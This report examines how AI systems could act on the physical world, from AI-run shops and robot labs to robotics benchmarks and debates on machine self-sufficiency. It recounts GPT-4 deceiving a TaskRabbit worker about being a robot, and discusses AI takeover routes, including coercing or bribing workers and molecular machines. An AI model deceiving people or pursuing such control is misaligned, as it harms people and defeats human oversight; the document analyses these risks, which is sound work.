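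Nearly all of this evidence concerns work that AI can do on a computer. Code, proofs and predictions of text are quick to produce and often quick to check. Clark's examples from biology and robotics involve laboratory work, but he gave no figures for how much faster that work had become. Altman said that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data are scarce. In September, the company Insilico Medicine gave the first patient in a new trial a lung disease drug that it had created with generative AI. Sanders reports that the trial is expected to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks.

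## By what routes could a machine mind act on the physical world?

The routes by which an AI system could act on the physical world differ mainly in how much they depend on people. An AI system could instruct workers, who would make every movement themselves. It could also run existing equipment, which people would still have to load, clean and repair. General-purpose robots could take over much of that work, though people would still build the robots and supply their power. A self-sufficient population of AI systems would do all of this without people.

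### Giving people instructions

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. It emailed requests for physical work to Andon Labs, the AI safety company that ran the experiment with Anthropic, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

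The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It priced tungsten cubes below what it had paid for them, and once told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Most of its failures came from poor business sense. Claude easily got boxes moved, but Andon's staff had agreed in advance to move them, so we can't tell from the experiment how strangers would respond.

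A second round used newer models and better tools, and the business expanded to New York and London. By December, it rarely had a losing week, according to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was making Claude check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI system, which Anthropic installed as Claude's manager, helped much less, since it approved requests for leniency towards customers about eight times as often as it refused them. People still stocked the shelves and stepped in when Claude ran into trouble. Claude once tried to hire a member of staff as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

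Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the lab signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI manager called Luna $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes another AI manager, at a café in Stockholm, that advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

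Neither business has done well. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon, about five months after it opened, with $60,000 of the money left. The café's manager, Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, arranged electricity and internet and got permits for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the bill for running the AI was at least as large as the café's revenue.

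Plenty of new cafés lose money under human managers, so the losses alone don't show that an AI system can't act through people. The amount of help the system needed is more informative. Luna wrote an attendance policy, lost track of it, and let one worker arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon told it to look up its own rules, and that people at Andon then carried out the decision. One of the clerks told a journalist that it was "almost like I'm running the store", according to Slashdot. Luna kept asking him to pick up an electrical cover set into the floor, which it had mistaken for a loose coaster, and he sometimes ignored its requests to avoid leaving customers unattended.

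Human workers quietly correct bad instructions that a motor or a valve would carry out, so this route tolerates more mistakes by the AI system. Their corrections also make it hard to say how much of what the shop physically does is due to the AI system. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that he doubted people could do much better than AI at running a vending machine, but admitted that shops and cafés were messier.

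An AI system can also get help from someone who doesn't know it is an AI. In a test that OpenAI described in its 2023 report on GPT-4, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle of the kind websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had set up the task and helped the model carry it out.

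### Running existing equipment

Computers already control much of the world's machinery. An AI system can use this machinery without learning to move anything, provided it can send sensible commands to the software that controls it. In 2018, for example, Google let an AI system directly adjust the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which a separate control program checked against safety limits. The AI system cut the energy needed for cooling by about 30 per cent on average.

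Laboratories allow a wider range of actions. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots run experiments sent over the internet. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the working contents of cells instead of living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and the robots combined the ingredients, incubated them and measured how brightly the resulting protein glowed. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next batch. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds.

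The best recipe cut the cost of a gram of protein by 40 per cent compared with the previous best, and raised the amount of protein per litre by 27 per cent, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The higher yield alone would have made each gram 21 per cent cheaper, which is only about half of the saving. To reach 40 per cent, a litre of the mixture must also have become about 24 per cent cheaper.

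The work took six months with minimal human intervention, R&D World reports. That is about a month per round, so GPT-5's processing probably took up a small part of the total. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the experiment's limitations significant. One limitation is that the headline results concern a single fluorescent protein, which is unusually easy to measure, and the best recipe for it may not be the best for others. But the experiment shows an AI system repeatedly getting intended physical results through machines, in a lab that people had designed for the purpose.

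A machine mind could also act through factories and vehicles, though people would still have to do some of the work. A computer-controlled machine tool can cut a part from a digital design, but somebody often has to clamp the metal in place. A driverless taxi can take a parcel across a city but can't carry it up the stairs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that this arrangement will last a long time because it is cheap. A simple robot that stands still can do 90 per cent of many tasks if a person puts a box of parts next to it.

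Commands sent to a power grid's control systems can cut off electricity to many people, though workers can sometimes restore it by hand. In December 2015, hackers got into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Workers went to the substations and restored it manually within hours. The equipment would have responded the same way if an AI system had sent the commands.

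### Controlling robots

A general-purpose robot could load the machine tool, carry the parcel upstairs and go to the substation. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, although Cotra concedes in her conversation with Lee that they are "not very useful right now". Part of the problem used to be that a language model could hardly connect to an unfamiliar robot.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude could help people control a robot. In August 2025, the company randomly split eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller and then with software they wrote themselves. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with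 Claude took about half as long. Its greatest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors, because the online instructions were confusing and sometimes wrong. The other team struggled with this for so long that the organizers gave it a hint. Because there was only one team with Claude and one without, a single talented programmer could account for much of the difference.

Claude could not do the work alone at that time, and it too got stuck connecting to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands, but gave no other help. The model's times are averages over three attempts.

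| | Time for the four tasks both human teams completed | Time for all five programming tasks compared | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | did not complete all five | 1,136 |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 264 minutes | 10,309 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 12 minutes 7 seconds | 1,045 |

The model still couldn't fetch the ball, because it moved the robot behind the ball and pushed without enough control to bring it home. People using the hand controller had managed this by watching where the ball went and correcting each movement. Ilie and colleagues also note that Claude did not have to write the low-level software that moves the robot's legs. So the rapid progress was in getting a machine to accept commands, which resembles ordinary programming, and much less in handling objects. The researchers think current models could probably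 fetch the ball with more time and better supporting software, since a colleague with more robotics experience had already done it.

### From an internet connection to molecular machines

Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence would act on the physical world without waiting for robots. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he considered a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, completing a year's thought in 31 seconds. Such a mind would find human hands unbearably slow and look for faster tools. He suggested molecular machines, whose parts are single molecules. With only an internet connection, the system would design suitable biological molecules and get people to make them without knowing what they were for. The molecules would form a crude machine that could build better ones, until the system could manufacture things itself. Yudkowsky imagined that getting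 from a design to the first machines might take about a week, or some 19,000 years of thinking at that speed.

The scenario requires that such machines are possible and that a system can design them with very little testing. Living cells are strong evidence that they are possible, because cells are full of molecular machines, and some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes from common materials. But the later stages of the scenario need machines that are much tougher and more versatile than anything in a cell, and scientists have argued about those for decades.

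In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines that would build almost any stable structure by guiding molecules into place. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers could never work. To control a chemical reaction, he said, an assembler would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once, and the "fingers" holding them would not all fit because they are made of atoms too. The atoms would also stick to the fingers.

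Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers. They would bring reactive molecules together in the right position and let them react. He cited the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, as proof that a molecular machine can follow instructions. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley replied that biological machines like this work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that his designs relied on mechanical positioning and needed neither water nor enzymes, but Smalley did not believe that mechanical motion alone could control a reaction precisely enough.

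Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle their disagreement. In 2006, a US National Research Council review concluded that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems would be able to make, how fast they would work or how many errors they would produce. Chemists have since built small molecular machines that join a few components in a set order, but these are far from a general-purpose factory. Smalley seems to have been right that Drexler's proposals left out a lot of difficult chemistry, but he did not show that they were impossible. His objection also doesn't apply to the early part of Yudkowsky's scenario, which uses proteins.

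The need for trial and error is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's timetable. In 2008, nobody could reliably predict a protein's folded shape, and he expected a superintelligence to solve the problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it in 2020, though it was nothing like a superintelligence. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century. No such collection exists for artificial machines with many moving parts, whose behaviour is also much harder to predict than the shape of a protein. GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots tried 36,000 mixtures just to improve a known process.

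A superintelligence would no doubt need fewer attempts than GPT-5. Yudkowsky argued in another 2008 essay, *That Alien Message*, that human scientists extract only a tiny part of the information in their observations, and that a much better mind could learn the same things from far less evidence. This is plausible, but if two designs fit all the existing evidence equally well and only one works, even a superintelligence couldn't tell which by thinking alone.

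Yudkowsky also regards his scenario as only an example, since a superintelligence would presumably find a better plan than he could. Refuting one route doesn't refute all of them, but any plan that depends on new kinds of machine will face the same uncertainty about untested designs. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, put manufacturing with atomic precision last, after a phase in which AI directs human labour and another in which machines replicate themselves.

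If a design needed twenty rounds of testing and each took a week, the work would take less than five months, which is not slow by ordinary standards. But the system would have to keep placing orders and getting results through people throughout, and any of them might become suspicious. A week seems far too short for the whole process, but there is no good argument that it would have to take decades.

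### Doing without people

In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first, it would only have to keep the power on and repair its buildings. To grow, it would eventually need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new data centres and power stations. The standard depends on what people have built as well as on what AI could do in principle. If AI systems knew how to run a power station but people still did all the maintenance, the systems might not be able to build enough robots before the electricity failed.

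No AI system is close to self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's systems depend on tens of millions of people. But she thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about the last few tasks left to people. Suppose 20 million people now do the necessary work. If machines took over 99 per cent of it, 200,000 people would still have to do the rest, and even at 99.99 per cent, 2,000 would. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might one day be enough to support millions of robots. Lee doubts it because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. If a material comes from a particular mine in Chile and the robots there can't do one part of the job, someone has to be at that mine.

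Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems to do these jobs because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Her reply is strongest for chip factories, where profits are very large, and weaker for the many ordinary suppliers whose work few companies have reason to automate. She expects general-purpose robots to do most of that work, so her forecast depends heavily on how quickly those robots improve.

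AI systems might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. In the same conversation, Cotra suggests superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to reproduce. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent systems would probably find some way to become self-sufficient, but thinks the technology might take decades to develop.

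### Would an AI system need robots to keep power?

Human rulers depend on other people to grow their food, guard their buildings and carry out their orders. An AI system with money, allies or convincing threats might rule in the same way, without robots. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. Lee, who is sceptical about robots, also thinks it will be technically possible for AI to run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace those people. He hopes nobody would put up with it.

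A machine mind would not have to be much more intelligent than its opponents. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. They could have the advantage if they coordinated with one another.

But anyone who depends on workers can lose power when the workers stop. In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and proclaimed a new German government. A general strike halted the city's transport and much of its electricity supply, civil servants refused to carry out orders, and the new government gave up within five days. An AI system would be even more vulnerable, because it needs electricity to think. Without operators and fuel deliveries, most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks, shutting down the chips the AI runs on.

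But a strike works only if enough people recognize the threat and act together. The workers at a power station might not know that an AI system had gained control of anything, and cutting off its electricity could also cut off power to hospitals and homes. A system with copies in many countries could survive the loss of several data centres. Many unpopular governments have lasted for decades even though their subjects could, in principle, have brought them down by refusing to work.

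Dependence on people is therefore a much better safeguard against extinction than against a loss of human control. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that a system that killed everyone while it still needed them would destroy itself. But she thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while people still did important physical work. It could then make people build the robots, mines and factories that would end its dependence. It would become harder to stop as the number of essential workers fell. A refusal to cooperate could be decisive if it needed millions of workers, but if it needed only a few hundred, it would have to bribe or threaten only them. Cotra wants researchers to map how many people the AI industry needs, and in which jobs, and to track the number over time.

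## What can robots do now, and what holds them back?

By late 2026, the best general-purpose robots could fold laundry, make espresso and peel vegetables, and they usually succeeded at tasks they had practised. But in a large independent trial on unfamiliar tasks, every system failed more than five times in six. Roboticists disagree about whether more data will close that gap, or whether robots also need something missing from today's data, such as touch.

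### How a robot model works

Most of the leading robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent one from the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence. If someone tells a two-armed robot to clean the kitchen, the system works roughly like this:

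1. A language model breaks the job into small steps and writes out the next one, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator can then produce pictures of how the scene should look a few moments later, from the viewpoints of the robot's own cameras. It makes new ones every four seconds, or sooner if the step changes.
3. The main network takes in up to four camera views, some earlier frames from each, the positions of the robot's joints, the instruction and the generated pictures. Most of this network comes from Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from text and images.
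4. A smaller part of the network starts with random numbers and refines them, in five passes, into a sequence of 50 commands for the joints. There may be several good ways to pick up a cup, and this method settles on one of them. An average of them all might miss the cup.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the network then plans again from new images. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so they follow each plan for half a second or less.

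The first two steps run alongside the control loop, so the arms don't have to wait for them. Google DeepMind divides the work similarly. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a reasoning model that talks to people and plans multi-step jobs, and leaves movement to a separate vision-language-action model.

The network learns to move by imitating recordings. Engineers give it the images and instruction from a recorded moment and adjust it until its commands resemble the recorded ones. But recordings differ in quality, and a network that imitates all of them equally will also learn the clumsy movements. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, its instructions specify top quality, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15 per cent of the recordings reached.

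### Where the movement data come from

Language models train on text that was already on the internet, but people have to record most robot training data on purpose. The usual method, teleoperation, is slow. A person moves the robot with hand controls or a virtual-reality headset while a computer stores the camera images and joint positions. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that was trained on over 100,000 hours of real robot movement. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need more than 50 years to record that much, not counting the time spent resetting the scene between attempts.

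Video of people doing chores is far more plentiful than data from robots. It shows what happens to the objects, but not how hard the person squeezed or which motor commands would make a two-fingered gripper do the same thing. In simulation, thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. This has worked very well for walking, but cloth, liquids and sliding contact are hard to simulate accurately.

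Robots can also learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence trained its π0.7 model partly on recordings of earlier models' attempts, including failures. A version trained without these recordings did worse on every task in the comparison.

### What the measured trials found

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time at tasks from its training data. It succeeds 60 to 80 per cent of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. In the most impressive test, the model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. Its recordings of laundry folding all came from other robots, most of them smaller and lighter, and it had to grip the cloth from a different angle. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with these arms, managed 80.6 per cent by remote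 control. The robot still folds less reliably than people using their own hands, who would hardly ever fail.

The model could also follow spoken coaching. It had not been trained on any recordings of a robot cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, but a person talked it through the job step by step. The researchers then used those instructions to train the planning part of the system, and the system did about as well without the coach.

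These are a company's tests of its own product, on tasks it chose. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much training data, it is hard to tell which tasks are new to the model. Chen (2026) argues more broadly in *Position* that a success rate doesn't show whether a robot succeeded because it understands something general about how objects move or because the test happened to resemble its training.

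*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI systems: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The tests took place at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. In September and October, paid operators made up tasks using whatever was at hand. Two systems then attempted each task in turn on the same robot, and the operator didn't know which was which. The trial covered 5,699 of these pairs of attempts.

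No system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any category, whether picking things up, opening and closing them, or using tools. The systems together succeeded 30.7 per cent of the time on the tasks that operators rated easiest and 0.4 per cent of the time on the hardest, where most attempts failed long before the last step.

The five specialized models did far better after Nguyen and colleagues gave each of them 100 demonstrations of a task, recorded in the same place and on the same robot as the test. Physical Intelligence's older model π0.5 then succeeded 93.6 per cent of the time with one two-armed robot and 84 per cent with a single arm. But no model completed any of the five tasks even once on a humanoid, the Unitree G1.

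| System | Task and setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Tasks from its training data | Often above 90% |
| π0.7 | Folding shirts with arms it had never used for laundry | 80% |
| Eight systems in RoboColosseum | New tasks at 124 sites, without practice | At most 13% in any category |
| π0.5 | Five tasks with a two-armed robot, 100 demonstrations each | 93.6% |
| Five specialized models | Five tasks with a humanoid, 100 demonstrations each | 0% |

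RoboColosseum didn't include π0.7 or any of Google DeepMind's robot models, so some of the difference between 60 per cent and 13 per cent may reflect progress since π0.5. Some of it must also come from who picked the tasks, since a company naturally tests its robot on jobs it seems able to do, while an operator in a food court may choose one it can't. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October, so somebody could now run the same trial on them.

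### Demonstrations and paid work

The public mostly sees robots on video, which proves that a robot did something at least once. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows its customers' machines at work. In one clip, played at double speed, a driverless wheel loader fills a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah. In another example, a two-armed robot smooths the edges of parts for its own assembly, after its makers spent four days improving the model. The company gives no success rates and says that real-world applications "are not easy".

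Google DeepMind announced two generations of its robot models in 2026. Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, controls a humanoid's whole body, from feet to fingertips. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes a demonstration in which a robot carries a watering can across a room and sets it on a shelf, although nobody had scripted the task. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new type of robot with a few hours of data.

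*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version of Gemini Robotics in November. On its product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity" with hands that can move in 22 different ways, but gives no figures to support this. Eight days after the announcement, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) wrote in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that mechanical hands are far less dexterous than human hands. Without a measured trial, their judgement is easier to believe than Google DeepMind's claim.

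Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, released a video in January in which its robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher without help in about four minutes. The company's best evidence comes from a BMW plant in South Carolina. Its robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there over 11 months, according to Sellers (2026) in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*. Figure aimed to place more than 99 per cent of the parts correctly and finish each cycle in 84 seconds. Tesla started building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in the last quarter of 2026, but has said much more about how many it will make than about how well they work.

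Digit, made by Agility Robotics, has the longest commercial record of any humanoid. It carries plastic storage boxes in warehouses and factories. According to Sellers, Agility told American regulators that Digit had moved about 25,000 boxes at the manufacturer Schaeffler's sites with roughly 98 per cent accuracy, which means about 500 errors if each involved one box. Each humanoid in these jobs does a single task in one controlled area.

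Few of these reports compare a robot's speed with a person's. Ai and colleagues compare π0.7 only with the company's earlier models, and find that it folds laundry and builds boxes faster. Specialized machines can be much quicker than people. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, describe a robot that climbs the walls of storage tanks with magnets and inspects the welds. An engineer at its manufacturer said it takes four days on a large spherical tank, while workers need scaffolding and 15 days to a month.

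### How many robots are there?

Nearly all working robots are industrial arms that repeat a fixed routine. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million of them in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before and more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. The total rose by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots in effect replaced old ones.

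Humanoids are far fewer, and estimates of their number differ. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives an estimate from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* and the market researcher IDC, whose count Sellers reports, give higher totals. The highest comes from a Chinese industry committee, in the report that Tao and Zhang describe.

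| Who counted | Humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 | Where most of them went |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 worldwide | Industrial and commercial uses, over 70% |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | Entertainment, data production and research, over 60% |
| IDC | Close to 25,000 worldwide | Laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres, about 70% |
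| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000 from China alone | No breakdown |

Robots from outside China can't explain the conflict, because Smart Analytics Global, IDC and the committee all attribute between 95 and 97 per cent of shipments to Chinese makers. The counts differ even for single companies. Smart Analytics Global credits AgiBot, the largest maker, with 8,400 robots, and Counterpoint with 9,700. The year before, IDC had put AgiBot first with about 5,200, but the rival maker Unitree said it had shipped more than 5,500, as CGTN (2026) reported.

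Part of the difference probably comes from what each organization counts. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, puts the number built in 2025 at over 20,000, whereas IDC (2026) counted slightly more than 18,000 shipped. A robot that its maker keeps for collecting data might appear in the first total and not in the second. The word "humanoid" is also vague. At the conference where the Chinese committee released its report, one exhibitor had a product with a human-shaped upper body on a wall-climbing base, which not everyone would count as humanoid. Tao and Zhang don't say how the committee arrived at its figure of 40,000. Three other estimates are between 19,000 and 25,000, so the committee's figure needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

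The sources may disagree about uses mostly because they define the categories differently. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives the 70 per cent share for industrial and commercial uses, and commercial use includes a robot hired to dance in a shopping centre. Counterpoint uses narrower categories, putting manufacturing at 13 per cent of shipments and warehouses at 5 per cent, or roughly 4,000 robots in total. IDC estimates that real-world work of all kinds accounts for about 30 per cent, or 7,500 robots, up from 16 per cent in 2025. Even the higher number is very small compared with the 5 million industrial arms.

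### Why easy things are hard

In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this difference, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without noticing how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we are not very good at it, but it may need less computation than catching a ball.

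In 2026, AI systems are still better at intellectual work than at physical tasks. They have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but they can't reliably tidy a stranger's desk. Claude programmed Anthropic's robot dog much faster than people had, but couldn't make it fetch the ball.

But the paradox only describes which skills came first, so robots may still acquire the others. Walking was very difficult for robots in 1988 and is now almost routine. General reasoning also seems to help with movement. In RoboColosseum's 901 direct comparisons, the general-purpose AI systems made more progress than the specialized robot models in 394 and less in 265. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were ahead by 12 and 11 percentage points of progress, while Grok 4.7 was behind by 7.5. So a more intelligent system may well be better at controlling a robot, but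 for now the advantage is small and success rates remain very low.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the main obstacle is data. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read all the text that trains a large language model. If a model learns from 13 trillion words, reading them at 240 words a minute, day and night, would take about 103,000 years. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of robot movement come to a little over 11 years, so by this measure robots have about 9,000 times less data to learn from.

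The comparison is rough because an hour of movement and an hour of reading don't contain the same amount of useful information. Children learn to handle objects in a few thousand waking hours, so 100,000 years can't be a strict requirement. Still, current learning methods need far more examples than a child does, and Goldberg doubts that video, simulation or teleoperation will soon provide enough data. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for some paid job and letting them collect data while they work.

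If robots keep improving with more data and larger models, progress might be quick. A fleet of 100,000 robots running nonstop would record 100,000 years of movement in a year. Physical Intelligence hopes to start a cycle in which developers collect demonstrations, train a model, test it and use its failures to decide what to record next. But few companies will buy 100,000 robots before the robots work well.

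A large fleet could also record very little new data. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data, and another without a random fifth. The version without the varied data did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. A million hours of moving the same boxes would therefore teach a robot much less than the number of hours suggests.

Otherwise, the 2026 results give the scaling side considerable support. When Ai and colleagues added more laundry recordings to π0.7's training, the model kept improving even as the average quality of the recordings fell, as long as each recording was labelled for quality. For π0.5, 100 demonstrations, perhaps a few hours of work, were enough to make it fairly dependable at a new task. The sceptics can reply that each new task still needed its own demonstrations, and that the humanoid could not complete any task after the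 same number. It was also unpredictable which tasks a model would learn. After the same training, one model opened a drawer every time but never got a marker into its holder, while another put the marker in 88 per cent of the time but never opened the drawer.

### Does dexterity need touch?

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the industry is collecting the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he criticized Figure and Tesla for planning to teach robots by showing them videos of people. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its palm and fingers. Brooks described an experiment in which a person took a match from a box and lit it in a few seconds, then needed about four times as long after an anaesthetic had numbed the fingertips, even though the person could see just as well as before.

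Brooks also argued that earlier successes in machine learning depended on more than the amount of data. Engineers spent decades finding good ways to record and prepare speech and images before networks learned from them. Nobody has done the same for touch, so he doubts that a network can learn dexterity from pictures alone, however many it gets.

π0.7 is evidence against the broadest form of this argument. It receives images and joint positions and has no touch sensors, yet it peels cucumbers and folds shirts. Cameras on a robot's wrists can show cloth stretching or a cup starting to slip, which partly makes up for the missing sense. But all the robots in that study have simple grippers with two parallel jaws, and Brooks was writing about hands. When DeepMind's model gained control of whole humanoids in July, Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*,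 wrote that dexterity still lagged. That fits Brooks's view better, though a press report is weak evidence.

Even if Brooks is right, engineers can add touch sensors to robots and record the data. His objection would then be about how long this takes, not about a permanent limit.

Teleoperation also helps separate the limits of a robot's body from those of the system that controls it. To train the models for RoboColosseum, people operated the humanoid by remote control and recorded 100 good demonstrations of each of the five tasks. The body could therefore do all five, although we don't know how many attempts the operators threw away. The models failed because they controlled it badly. A much better mind could presumably get a lot more out of existing robots, at least on tasks that a human operator can make them do.

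### Reliability, batteries and safety

A robot that usually works may still be useless for a long job. If it succeeds at each task 93.6 per cent of the time, it gets through ten in a row only about 52 per cent of the time. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99 per cent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. These mistakes matter less if the robot notices them and can try again. It can pick up a dropped sock in a few seconds, but it may injure somebody if it drops a cup of hot coffee.

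Batteries are a smaller problem. Figure says its Figure 03 humanoid runs for about five hours on a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, which holds about as much energy as a person gets from a day's food. Unitree says its G1 runs for about two hours. In a factory, robots can take turns at a charger, and a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH can change its own battery in about three minutes. Working far from a power supply would be harder.

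Factories have traditionally kept people safe by putting robots behind fences and cutting the power when anyone comes near. Cutting the power doesn't make a two-legged robot safe, because it falls over. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 80 centimetres releases about as much energy as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from nearly 10 metres. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid.

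Arms fixed to a table can be dangerous too. During RoboColosseum's tests with the two-armed robot, operators stopped one model for safety reasons after one attempt to open a drawer, and another after nine attempts at a microwave task. Google DeepMind (2026) bars users from using its robot models for anything safety-critical.

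## Could robots that build robots make industry grow explosively?

If machines could do every job involved in making more machines, industry could probably double in size every year or two, even with methods that factories already use. World output now takes more than 20 years to double. Today's robots are far from being able to do all those jobs, and these estimates describe what could follow full automation without predicting when it will happen. Growth might speed up further after that, but the evidence for doublings in weeks or days is much weaker.

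### Machines that copy themselves

Von Neumann gave the first clear account of how a machine could reproduce. In lectures in the late 1940s, he imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts. One unit could build anything that a set of coded instructions described, and another could copy instructions. To reproduce, the machine would follow its own instructions to build a second machine, then give it a copy of them. Because the machine copied the instructions directly, they did not have to contain a description of themselves, which would have led to an endless regress. Living cells also both follow and copy the instructions in their DNA, though biologists did not yet know this.

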